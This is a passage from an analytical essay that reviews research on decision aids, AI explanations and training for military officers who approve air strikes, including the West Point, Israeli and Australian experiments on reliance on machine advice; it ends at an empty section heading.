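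The researchers measured accuracy as the distance between an officer's ratings and the trainers' average on a six-point scale. The average distance fell from 1.09 to 0.98 in the training group and from 1.13 to 1.06 in the control group, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Officers who had learned the tree reported less mental demand, though the difference was barely significant (p = .049). They did not report less time pressure, effort or overall workload.

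Banks and colleagues conclude that the tree is as accurate as the standard method and less demanding. The evidence for equal accuracy is weak, because a trial of 58 people could easily miss a modest difference in either direction. The test also favoured the tree, because all six scenarios came from the 32 used to build it, and answers were judged against those of the same trainers it was modelled on. Even so, the officers who learned the tree did no better than those who hadn't.

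Imitating experts is also risky for targeting. The rule that best predicted when the trainers would attack used only the platoon's approach and the enemy's strength. Civilians entered the combined tree because they mattered for the other three options. The trainers may have had good reasons for this in these scenarios, but a rule can predict what experts choose and still leave out a question the law requires. Banks and colleagues ask whether it is acceptable to train people to ignore most of the information they have. They expect such trees to supplement the army's usual method, not replace it.

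### Rules that a machine discovers

A computer can also find the rule. *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues, 2022) treats a decision as a series of look-ups, each with a cost. The software learns by trial and error which fact to look up next and when to stop, balancing the quality of the final choice against the cost of looking. Other programs condense this strategy into a logical formula, which they turn into ordered steps. The steps are then translated into plain English using a dictionary that the researchers wrote.

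In an experiment with 109 people, one task was to choose the cheapest of three mortgages after revealing up to three of nine interest rates. Half the participants saw the software's advice to look at the long-term rates first. They chose the cheapest mortgage 80.7 percent of the time, compared with 46.8 percent for those without the advice. The advice stayed on the screen throughout, so the result is evidence for a short-term boost.

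The format of the advice matters too. In an earlier experiment with 42 people, those given step-by-step instructions followed the strategy in 85 percent of their look-ups, compared with 69 percent for those given a flowchart for checking each possible look-up.

Later work has moved towards teaching people the strategies so that they can use them unaided. *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) reports that people who trained with a tutoring program learned better planning strategies than people who practised alone. *Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects* (Heindrich and Lieder, 2024) extends the approach to choosing between projects and again finds that a tutor improved people's strategies. *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability* (2025) uses an algorithm to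 construct fast-and-frugal trees for allocating treatments. The algorithm tries the exit on either side of each check and keeps the tree that best meets its objective.

To do this for targeting, an army would have to put a number on each outcome, such as a missed launcher or a dead child, before the software could learn anything. An officer who later followed the steps might never see those numbers. The army would also need suitable data. Keller and Katsikopoulos found that a standard model trained on their 1,053 harmless incidents could learn only that no vehicle is ever hostile. Adding the seven attacks would have taught it to treat every lone driver as an attacker.

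### A rule understood or a script followed

Drilling an officer in a rule builds competence only if they understand the rule well enough to use it with judgment, rather than just following the steps as a script. One could test this by checking whether they can explain the rule, notice when it fails and depart from it when they should.

Becker and colleagues concede that they don't know why people followed their advice. People may have understood why long-term rates matter, or they may have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. Following the advice blindly would have worked equally well, because the mortgage with falling rates was always the cheapest. A real borrower who plans to sell the house in three years should look at the early rates first, and a borrower who understood the advice would know that. Becker and colleagues suggest that future studies ask people why they followed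 the strategy and test whether they understand its logic.

Explanations are weak evidence of skill, as they are of authorship, because an army can drill officers to recite the reason for a rule as easily as the rule itself. People can also acquire a skill without hearing any explanation. Becker and colleagues describe an earlier tutor that praised people for good look-ups and made them wait after bad ones, and those people then planned better in a different task.

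A better sign of understanding is whether an officer notices when a rule fails. An officer who knows why a second source matters will object if the watchlist came from the same footage, while one who is only following the steps will approve because all three checks passed. Trainers could test for this by planting nominations that pass every check for a bad reason. For instance, the newest image might show a different truck, or both sensor reports might come from one camera. Officers who understand the rule should reject the planted nominations and still approve the sound ones. Banks and colleagues' trial could not test this because it had no scenarios designed to make the decision tree fail.

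People may depart from a rule without having understood it. In another of Becker and colleagues' tasks, planning a cheap road trip, only half of people's look-ups matched the advice on their screens. In about a fifth of the cases where people departed from the recommended strategy, they looked nothing up before choosing. At a checkpoint, the freedom to depart from a rule also allows prejudice to influence decisions again.

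An army could let any officer stop a strike that the rule permits, but require a second officer's agreement to approve one that the rule rejects. An officer who saw children gathering around a truck could then hold fire even though the truck had passed every check. But some valid targets would escape while an officer looked for a colleague. This arrangement would suit approvers better than soldiers at a checkpoint, who may have to act alone when they see a rifle pointing out of a car with three people in it.

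## Screens that recommend an answer and screens that support the user's own reasoning

An officer who is free to stop a strike that the rules permit still has to notice a reason to stop it. What the screen shows first affects how likely the officer is to notice one. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, distinguish reasoning backward from a finished solution from reasoning forward towards one. Showing the evidence first makes the officer work out an answer instead of looking for faults in one already given.

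### Four screens for one truck

Suppose an aid has footage of a truck with a long metal arm, which could belong to a rocket launcher or a crane. Its designers could present the truck in at least four ways:

1. Recommendation with explanation. The screen shows "rocket launcher, strike recommended" and lists the features behind the label, such as the length of the arm. The officer reads this and accepts or rejects it.
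2. Evidence without a recommendation. The screen shows the footage, its age and the other sensor's report, and may highlight a detail such as a counterweight behind the cab. The officer decides what the truck is and what to do about it.
3. A required first judgment. The officer studies the footage and enters "launcher", "crane" or "can't tell". Only then does the aid's label appear, and the officer can keep the first answer or change it.
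4. Feedback on the officer's own reasoning. The officer writes, "Launcher, because the arm is raised and nobody is building anything here." The software replies that there is a building site 300 metres to the north.

A recommendation is not a boost, because the officer can accept it without understanding anything about the truck. An explanation of the recommendation is a boost only if officers learn something from it that they can use on the next truck. Evidence shown without a recommendation is a short-term boost when the display makes the evidence easier to interpret. Showing a picture of a crane beside one of a launcher might do this. Highlighting the truck's counterweight is a nudge, though it also shows the officer a reason to think the truck is a crane.

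Feedback on the officer's reasoning comes closest to a boost, whereas requiring a first judgment or a written reason is not one by itself. The feedback helps the officer assess the truck on the screen. After reading about nearby building sites three times, the officer may also start to look for them unprompted, which would make the feedback a long-term boost.

### Caution and discernment

These labels are guesses until someone measures whether officers discriminate better with each screen, which a fall in approvals cannot show. The usual measure of discrimination in signal detection theory is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). If H is the share of valid nominations that officers approve and F is the share of invalid ones that they approve, then

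d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Officers who approve valid and invalid nominations at the same rate have a d′ of zero, whatever that rate is.

Here are three invented screens, with the share of decisions that would be correct for two different mixes of nominations:

| Screen | Valid approved | Invalid approved | d′ | Correct if half are valid | Correct if 90% are valid |
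|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 1.12 | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| B | 85% | 30% | 1.56 | 77.5% | 83.5% |
| C | 72% | 30% | 1.11 | 71.0% | 71.8% |

Replacing screen A with screen C would cut an army's wrongful approvals by more than half but barely change d′. The army might mistake the drop for a sign that its officers had become more perceptive, but they could have achieved the same reduction with screen A by demanding more evidence before each approval.

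Screen B helps officers tell valid nominations from invalid ones. Officers using B approve no more invalid nominations than those using C, and they approve 13 more of every 100 valid ones. If they approved as readily as officers using A, and so approved 95 percent of the valid nominations, they would approve about 53 percent of the invalid ones instead of 70.

The last two columns show why overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well officers tell valid nominations from invalid ones. When half the nominations are valid, C looks better than A, though officers are no better at telling them apart with C. When 90 percent are valid, A looks best, because approving nearly everything is then usually right.

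The formula for d′ assumes that officers' impressions of valid and of invalid nominations follow bell curves of equal width, which may be only roughly true. The formula also doesn't determine how cautious officers should be. An army that thinks a wrongful strike is far worse than a missed launcher may want B's discernment with even more caution.

Researchers who study AI advice often report overreliance instead, the share of wrong recommendations that people follow. Used alone, it has the same weakness as the approval rate, since someone who rejected every recommendation would have an overreliance of zero. Researchers therefore also need to report underreliance, the share of correct recommendations that people reject.

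### Showing people where to look

The simplest alternative to a recommendation is a signal that a decision matters. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested such signals in a 2025 working paper, *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*, with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held official master titles. In some games, software revealed the best move at certain critical moments (an "action signal"). In others, it marked those moments as important without suggesting a move (an "attention signal"). Players also played some games without help.

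Action signals and attention signals both led to better play than no help. Action signals improved the current move more, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on later moves. After attention signals, players slowed down, improved the current move somewhat less, and also played better on later moves. For expert players, an attention signal provided over 70 percent of the benefit of an action signal. Novices got a smaller share of that benefit and often needed more explicit support.

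The researchers think that being given the move reduced players' effort and interrupted their train of thought. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues suggest another possible reason in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, which discusses chess advice in general. A strong engine's best move is best only if the right moves follow it, and a human may not find them. On that view, players struggled because the engine had led them into positions that were too hard for them. Either way, someone who acts on advice without understanding it is poorly prepared for what comes next. An officer who approves a strike on a recommendation still has to watch the truck until the weapon arrives, and may be slow to see a reason to call off the strike.

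Attention signals are only as good as the software's ability to identify critical moments. A chess engine can identify them, but a targeting aid may assign its highest confidence to trucks it has mislabelled. Officers could also come to treat unmarked nominations as safe.

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, distinguishes augmentation, in which a person does better with AI than without it, from synergy, in which the pair does better than either alone. The chess result is also modest by this standard, because the signals produced augmentation but almost certainly not synergy, since a modern engine alone would beat every one of the players.

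A screen that gives evidence without a recommendation can show much more than a warning light. When an airliner has to divert, pilots must gather facts about the surrounding airports from several sources. Zhang and Reicherts describe one of their own experiments, in which software gathered those facts into one table, kept it up to date and highlighted possible problems at each airport. Pilots accepted this software better than software that recommended an airport. They also over-relied on it less often and took about as long to decide.

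Pilots decided fastest when they had both the table and a recommendation, probably because they could check the recommendation against facts they already knew. This suggests that designers of targeting aids need not exclude recommendations. They could show the sensor reports and their ages throughout, then add the recommended action once the officer has been following the evidence. This helps only if the evidence arrives gradually. When a nomination appears already complete, with 20 seconds to decide, the officer has had no chance to follow the evidence.

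### Explanations that people learn from

Two studies cast doubt on early designers' hope that an explanation would be enough to make people use recommendations wisely. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues found that people followed wrong advice less often if they had to decide for themselves before seeing it, though they disliked working that way. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), Gajos and Mamykina found that people did not learn to make better decisions themselves from recommendations with explanations, even when the explanations contained useful facts. People did learn from explanations that came without a recommendation, presumably because they had to read them to reach an answer.

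A later experiment suggests that people can also learn from a recommendation if its explanation addresses the mistake they were about to make. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose the best of seven exercises for a series of fictional characters. One was Natalie, a retired woman of 62 who wants to build muscle, become more flexible and exercise indoors with a group. The AI suggests pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, while a contrastive explanation says that many people would choose resistance training but that pilates is better for flexibility.

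To write such explanations, the researchers trained one model on an expert's choices and another on ordinary people's choices. Software then found where the two models' answers differed, and a language model described those differences in prose.

The 628 participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with one of the designs, then five more alone. The last five show what they had learned:

| Design | Correct during the 14 questions | Wrong suggestions followed | Correct alone afterwards |
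|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a likely human answer | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| First judgment, then a contrast with it | 57% | 59% | 43% |

After the help was removed, people who had seen the contrast with a likely human answer did significantly better than those who had seen ordinary explanations. This is better evidence of a long-term boost than exists for most screen designs, although "long-term" here means a few minutes. People who had seen a contrast with a randomly chosen exercise got 41 percent correct afterwards, so anticipating the likely mistake may matter, but the difference between the two contrasts was only marginally significant.

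The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who had AI help and scored below 20 percent, but they do not mention excluding low scorers who had no AI. If they kept those people, all the AI designs would look somewhat better than they were, though this should not affect the comparisons among the designs.

The results are worrying for the four of the 14 questions on which the AI was wrong. People followed its wrong suggestions more than half the time, whatever explanation they saw, and were right 14 percent of the time, against 29 percent for people without help. They had learned something about exercise, but not when to doubt the AI. An approver needs to know both the subject and when to doubt the aid, because an officer who knows a lot about launchers can still trust an aid that performs poorly in the valley where it is being used.

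Requiring people to make a first judgment did not reduce overreliance this time. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the contrastive explanation cancelled the benefit, because it gave people specific reasons to think their own choice was worse. The explanation was just as persuasive when the AI was wrong. People in this group also felt less competent and less free than those who saw the contrast before deciding. A safer screen might record the officer's first judgment and then present the evidence against both that judgment and the aid's label.

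The experiment is also a clear case of augmentation without synergy. People's scores rose from 31 percent to about 57 percent with the AI's help, but the AI alone would have scored 71 percent. Copying every answer would have raised their scores on those questions, but they would have learned less. Accepting lower accuracy so that people learn might be reasonable for exercise plans. For air strikes, an army would have to ask who would be harmed by the extra mistakes, and it could teach on old cases instead, where a mistake kills nobody.

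### Comments on the officer's own plan

A designer can have a tool ask users for their reasoning instead of guessing at it. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this with investment decisions in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*. Participants chose a set of funds for an investor with a given profile, using two tools based on language models. RecommendAI proposed funds and gave a short reason for each. ExtendAI asked participants to describe their plan and the reasons for it, then inserted feedback into their text, pointing out factors they had missed.

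With ExtendAI, people made fewer trades and had slightly better diversified portfolios. They seemed to correct specific weaknesses in a plan they understood, whereas with RecommendAI they judged the suggestions one at a time. But RecommendAI took less mental effort and gave people more new ideas, and participants were evenly split on which they preferred. ExtendAI's feedback came too late for some, who had already settled on a plan and found it hard to take in a suggestion that didn't fit.

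People also seemed to feel more ownership of the decisions they made with ExtendAI, and tended to blame RecommendAI when a result disappointed them. That feeling is weak evidence that they made the decisions themselves, since people can feel that a decision is theirs without having weighed the reasons for it. Asking people for their reasons first at least gives them reasons to weigh.

ExtendAI adds its points to the user's own text, so the finished rationale mixes the two. This drawback matters more in targeting than in investing. If an officer wrote "launcher, arm raised" and the software turned this into a careful paragraph about sensors and bystanders, an investigator could not tell which of those reasons the officer had considered. A targeting aid should keep the officer's words separate from its own comments and record what the officer changed in response.

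### Explanations and responsibility

*Unveiling the hidden layer*, a 2026 article by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues in Decision Support Systems, also centres on blame. The researchers asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI. For 102 of them, the screen also showed how much features of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers altered the AI's input so that its advice was right only half the time. They counted how often people gave up a correct first judgment for wrong advice, and how often they gave up a wrong one for correct advice.

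Afterwards, participants rated how transparent the AI seemed, how competent it was and how far it was responsible for the outcome. The researchers fitted a statistical model that splits the link between transparency and following wrong advice into several paths. Each figure below is the expected change, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation of perceived transparency:

| Path from perceived transparency to following wrong advice | Size |
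|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Overall, people who found the AI more transparent followed more of its wrong advice. They also tended to trust it more and to hold it more responsible, and both tendencies were associated with giving up more correct judgments. Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent gave up fewer correct judgments.

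If explanations have this effect on approvers, they could weaken an approver's authorship of the decision while appearing to support it. An officer who can see why the aid chose a target may feel that the aid has done the weighing. Matschak and colleagues suggest reminding users that the final decision is theirs and asking those who change their minds to justify accepting the AI's explanation.

However, the evidence for the effect is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but not the feelings of trust and responsibility. Participants reported those feelings after the task, and someone who had often followed the AI might describe it as responsible for that reason. The randomised comparison showed much weaker relationships. Seeing explanations had a correlation of only 0.10 with holding the AI responsible and about 0.11 with following wrong advice,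 both below the roughly 0.14 needed for statistical significance in a sample of 200. So people who find an AI transparent tend to hold it responsible, but it is not clear that adding explanations to a screen makes them do so.

### Steering people to a computed answer

Some designers openly aim to steer people rather than inform them. In *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. An AI model recommended an answer, and the language model GPT-4 wrote a short analysis of how each fact about the person might support or undermine it. These analyses did not give the AI model's actual reasons. The prompt described the study to GPT-4 as "aimed at enhancing human trust in AI system advice".

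Showing people all the analyses, or showing them in random order, did not significantly improve their decisions. The researchers then built software to choose among them. It first predicts what the person would decide alone and combines this with the AI's recommendation into a "target decision", which is usually more accurate than either. It then estimates how each analysis would change the chance that the person makes that decision:

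U = log [P(target decision after the analysis) / P(target decision before it)].

If an analysis would raise the chance from 40 to 50 percent, its U is log 1.25, or about 0.22. An analysis that would lower the chance has a negative U. The software plans several steps ahead, shows the most promising analysis, notes whether the person agrees with it, and stops when no remaining analysis is likely to help.

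In practice, it tended to show analyses that favored whichever side it had picked. In the income task, 64 percent of the analyses it showed supported the AI's recommendation when that was the target, compared with 11 percent when it was not. It might mention that a person had a professional job to increase reliance on a prediction of high income, or that the person was divorced to reduce it.

This worked fairly well. People followed significantly fewer wrong recommendations in both tasks, without rejecting significantly more correct ones. They were also more accurate than people who saw the same analyses in other orders. They did better than people who saw only the AI's recommendation in the income task, but Li and colleagues report no significant gain over that group in the reoffending task.

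So a nudge can improve discrimination, at least while it is on the screen. A rise in d′ is necessary but not sufficient evidence of a boost, because the improvement may come from the software that picks the arguments rather than from the user's own skill. Only a test without the software, like Buçinca and colleagues' last five questions, could distinguish a boost from a nudge, and Li and colleagues did not report one.

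Unlike a default, each analysis gives the person a reason. But the software selects these reasons for their effect, and with a different goal it would have selected reasons for the opposite decision. An officer could carefully weigh three points in favour of a strike and still be relying on a selection made to produce approval. Li and colleagues warn that the direction of the nudge is fairly easy to set, and that someone could use the method to push judges towards harsher decisions for certain groups. A commander who wanted more approvals would only need to change the software's goal.

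The same analyses could support a boost if the software showed the strongest point on each side and left the officer to compare them. Showing both might produce fewer correct decisions than the steering did, but it would be harder to abuse.

### Learning from the machine

In *Boosting human competences with interpretable and explainable artificial intelligence*, Stefan Herzog and Matija Franklin (2024) proposed a more ambitious use of AI, in which a model can help people judge better themselves by showing them which features of a case matter and how to use them. An interpretable model, such as a fast-and-frugal tree, is one that a person can follow in full. Most explanations of complex models are approximations added afterwards, and Matschak and colleagues note that these can be incomplete or misleading.

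Officers may learn the wrong cue if they see only an approximate explanation of a model instead of its actual rule. Suppose a model has learned that launchers in one valley park under trees while cranes park beside roads. If officers can read that rule, they can use it when the aid is down, and they can object that it will fail once the enemy starts parking launchers beside roads. An approximate explanation might mention only the shape of the vehicle's arm, which would teach officers a cue the model had not relied on.

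Few experiments could have detected such learning. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton, Herzog, Hertwig and colleagues (2026) re-examined 74 studies from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which had found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. The typical study had one session, about 30 questions, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were correct. Only ten of the 74 gave such feedback in any condition, and only three of those looked at how people's use of the AI changed over time.

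They then compared the results with and without feedback. Hedges' g measures how far the pair outperformed the better partner, in standard deviations, with negative values where the pair did worse:

| Conditions | Hedges' g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

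Explanations were associated with worse teamwork when people never found out who had been right, and perhaps with better teamwork when they did. A plausible reason is that an explanation can sound convincing whether or not the answer is correct, and people learn which ones to trust only through experience. But the estimate for explanations with feedback is based on 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies randomly varied feedback, so the ones that offered it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments to settle the question.

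Their argument is encouraging for targeting because earlier experiments, which gave participants no chance to learn, may have underrated what people can do with an aid. It is also awkward because approvers seldom get reliable feedback either, and an officer who receives it only for approved targets learns nothing about the valid ones they turned down. An army could partly make up for this by mixing old cases with known answers into practice sessions, and by sending someone to check a random sample of rejected nominations where that is safe.

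### From chess and used cars to air strikes

A chess move can be checked against an engine's score, and an estimate of a car's price against the actual price. Whether a truck is a launcher also has a right answer, which someone may eventually learn. Nobody has an answer key for whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive, so researchers cannot calculate a d′ for that judgment. A screen that improves identification may not improve the judgment about civilian deaths, and might worsen it if an officer who is sure about the launcher gives less thought to the house next door.

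The participants also differed from approvers, since most of those judging exercises, incomes and cars were online workers with no special knowledge. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that experts often rely on AI much as other people do, but say that nobody knows whether experts would learn from it in the same way. The chess masters and airline pilots are closer to experienced approvers, and both groups did well with support that left the answer to them. Experiments on soldiers and cadets provide more direct evidence.

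Higher stakes could change the results in either direction. Matschak and colleagues cite research showing that people think more carefully when they expect to have to justify a decision, as an officer usually does. But the officer also has more reason than a car buyer to want someone else to share the blame. No one in these experiments tried to deceive the AI, but an enemy might, for example by putting a crane's counterweight on a launcher.

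The AI in these experiments was also wrong unusually often, on half of the cars and two of every seven exercise questions. An approver whose aid is wrong once in 50 nominations would see few errors to learn from and have less reason to expect the next one. If people follow wrong advice more than half the time when they could have noticed several mistakes in a quarter of an hour, they may well do the same after a month without a mistake. This is a guess, but an army could test it by planting false nominations in an exercise and counting how many are approved.

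## What training does for soldiers who receive machine advice

Three research teams have tested how cadets or soldiers respond to machine advice in simulated military tasks. Only one of their studies covers training in any depth, and that team did not train anyone itself.

### West Point cadets and unfamiliar aircraft

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. They began with five practice rounds, with feedback and no time limit. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to judge each of ten more aircraft, with some of the features obscured. In the five easier rounds, a careful look was enough to get the answer right.

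After most answers, a cadet received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep the answer or change it. Cadets read that the adviser had been extensively tested for this task or was still being tested. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all 25 or younger and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

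Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 percent of cases and the public in 11.6 percent. The paper's summary tables give 14 and 23 percent instead, with no explanation for the difference. In both sets of figures, cadets switched a little more than half as often as the public.

The cadets were also more likely to switch when the adviser was well tested (8.5 percent of the time) than when it was still in testing (4.6 percent), while the public switched about equally often for both (11.7 and 11.4 percent). It made little difference to either group whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. Kahn and her co-authors see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. But because right and wrong advice came at random, the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets responded to a cue that would be sensible to use in real life, but this does not show that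 they could tell when the advice was wrong.

For errors, the researchers looked only at the easier rounds with AI advice:

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong advice ("automation bias") | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch to correct advice ("algorithm aversion") | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

These percentages are shares of all rounds, including those where the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the predicted rates of automation bias are 18.2 percent for the public and 8.3 percent for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

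The figures for algorithm aversion are much less useful. The cadets' 516 rounds roughly match the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 percent ≈ 519). The advice would have been correct in roughly 258 of them, and cadets kept their answer in 229. If they rejected correct advice in all 229, their first answers would have been wrong in nearly nine out of ten of the 258 rounds, yet they got 77 percent right in practice. Most of them had probably given the right answer already, so they had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

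### Other reasons the cadets did better

The press presented this as evidence that training works, for instance in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the study, said more cautiously in the same article that training "could be effective" and that the cadets' training was probably not typical of the military. The paper also says that it cannot prove that training explains the result.

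The explanation is plausible. West Point teaches every cadet about working with AI, and made humans and machines its theme for the 2024–25 academic year. The cadets scored about twice as high as the public on AI knowledge. They were more excited about AI, more worried about its dangers, and less inclined to believe it is more accurate than people.

But West Point selects its students, so cadets and the public were not randomly assigned groups. Only 45 percent of the cadets invited to the study completed it. Men made up 72 percent of the cadets and 43 percent of the public sample. The two surveys were three years apart, and chatbots became common in that time. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on technical knowledge and that most people still know little about AI, but they say that greater exposure since 2022 undoubtedly accounts for some of the cadets' higher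 AI scores.

A bigger problem is that the cadets were better at the task before they received any advice. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, about what guessing would produce with two possible answers. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, but following wrong advice counts as automation bias in the study. A cadet who has clearly seen the tail has a good reason to reject advice that contradicts it.

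The cadets may therefore have resisted bad advice because they could do the job themselves. That would still support boosting, since their resistance would come from competence. But it would also suggest that armies should teach officers to recognise launchers and cranes, as well as teaching them about AI.

The gap between the groups remains after the researchers' statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment may be incomplete. Within the groups, people with more AI background were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice, which makes it harder to credit AI education for the gap. Earlier work by Horowitz and Kahn suggests that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI before more knowledge corrects this, and a model that tests for a steady trend could miss that pattern.

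An academy could easily test the training explanation by giving its AI lessons to a randomly chosen half of a class before the aircraft task and to the other half afterwards.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross, appeared in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July and found that people were more willing to approve strikes based on human intelligence. Its abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system in detail. Participants in the project assess intelligence about a target that comes from either AI or human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting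 Processes*.

The preference for human sources was strongest when many civilians were likely to be harmed, and Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias. The study is the largest of the three military studies and the closest to an approver's job, so it is a serious challenge to the view that soldiers will approve whatever the software proposes.

It is less clear that the participants were making a mistake, because someone can prefer one source to another without rejecting correct advice. An officer who does not know how often the software is wrong could reasonably be cautious and demand more from it before a strike that may kill a family. We could call the preference an error only if we knew that the AI nominations were at least as good as the human ones.

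The participants also knew that nobody would die. An officer in a war may have a queue of nominations and a commander who wants them cleared, so the experiment does not refute the testimony about 20-second approvals in Gaza. Procedures and pressure could lead even people who would otherwise distrust the software to approve its nominations quickly.

The extra detail that closed the gap between the two sources was three pieces of source data, according to a reader who cites the paper's figures in a comment on Schneier's post. According to the abstract, such features reduced aversion and encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations.

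Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account reports whether participants became better at telling valid nominations from invalid ones. Suppose that half of the AI's nominations are valid and that an explanation raises overall approval from 50 to 60 percent. These invented figures show three ways that could happen:

| | Valid approved | Invalid approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the explanation | 70% | 30% | 50% |
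| After, if officers use it to find valid targets | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| After, if it makes them readier to approve anything | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| After, if it makes bad nominations look convincing | 70% | 50% | 60% |

Only the first of these outcomes would clearly be a boost. In the last, officers would be worse judges than before, even though their aversion to the software would have fallen by the same amount. The gap in approval between human and software nominations could also close because people approve fewer human nominations once they see what those are based on.

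The same reader comments that people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, a course on confidence scores would not address an important influence on approvals.

### Labels on an Australian gunner's screen

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) reports experiments from 2024 with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and played a gunner using a remote-controlled weapon to protect colleagues on patrol. In one series, a stranger comes out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or woman walks past with a gun or a phone. The trainees could fire by clicking on the person, but their orders allowed this only after they had positively identified hostile intent.

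Some clips carried correct or incorrect labels like those an object-recognition system would produce, and others had no labels. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it followed the orders and the law of war. Shooting was right in some clips and wrong in others, so the study tests discrimination better than the Israeli one does.

Whether right or wrong, the labels made no statistically significant difference, but what the person was carrying often did. In the cabin clips, trainees made far more mistakes when the person had a camera. If the published coefficients are from an ordinary logistic model, then averaging over the other factors, trainees decided correctly about 93 percent of the time in the clearer footage when the person had a rifle but only about 29 percent when the person had a camera, so they seem to have shot most of the people with cameras.

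Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes enough to ignore the labels. If the 29 percent figure is right, that trust was badly misplaced, and correct labels could have prevented many mistakes. In the other series, about 95 percent of decisions were correct anyway, so correct labels could hardly have helped, though wrong ones could still have done harm.

"No significant difference" also does not rule out a modest effect. For correct labels in the clearer cabin clips, the margin of error is wide enough to include a change of about ten percentage points in either direction where decisions were evenly split, and an effect of that size would matter to an army.

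The researchers warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and they think this may have led some to ignore the labels altogether. The warning resembles a very small piece of training, but a poor one, because it did not help trainees judge which labels to doubt. A lesson on when the software confuses cameras with rifles might have worked better. But every trainee received the warning, so the study provides no way to measure its effect.

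### Why the three results differ

The studies appear to disagree about whether soldiers trust machines too much, too little or not at all. In fact they measured different things:

| | West Point | Israel | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 cadets | 2,015 military personnel | 81 trainee officers |
| What the machine gave them | An answer, after their own | Intelligence about a target | Labels on video |
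| Main comparison | Cadets with the public | AI with human sources | Labels with no labels |
| What the researchers measured | Changed answers | Approval of strikes | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire |
| Main result | Cadets followed wrong advice less often | More approval for human sources | No detectable effect of labels |

How much participants could see for themselves probably matters a good deal. The Australians watched the person directly, and the West Point cadets had looked at the aircraft and committed to an answer before any advice arrived. Both groups could make a judgment without the machine. An approver who receives a finished intelligence assessment has much less direct evidence, so the source of the assessment matters more.

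The stakes also differed. The Israeli scenarios involved civilian deaths, and participants preferred human sources most strongly when many deaths were likely. The West Point task described no victims of misidentifying an aircraft, and the cadets treated humans and algorithms alike. The Israeli participants may also have had opinions about systems like Lavender from the news or their own service.

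Shereshevsky argues that researchers should now look for the conditions that produce too much or too little reliance. The three studies support his argument. They also suggest that a course designed to make officers more sceptical could help people like the West Point public sample but make things worse for people like the Australian trainees, who already ignored correct labels. An army needs to find out which error its own officers make before it writes the course.

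### What other training experiments add

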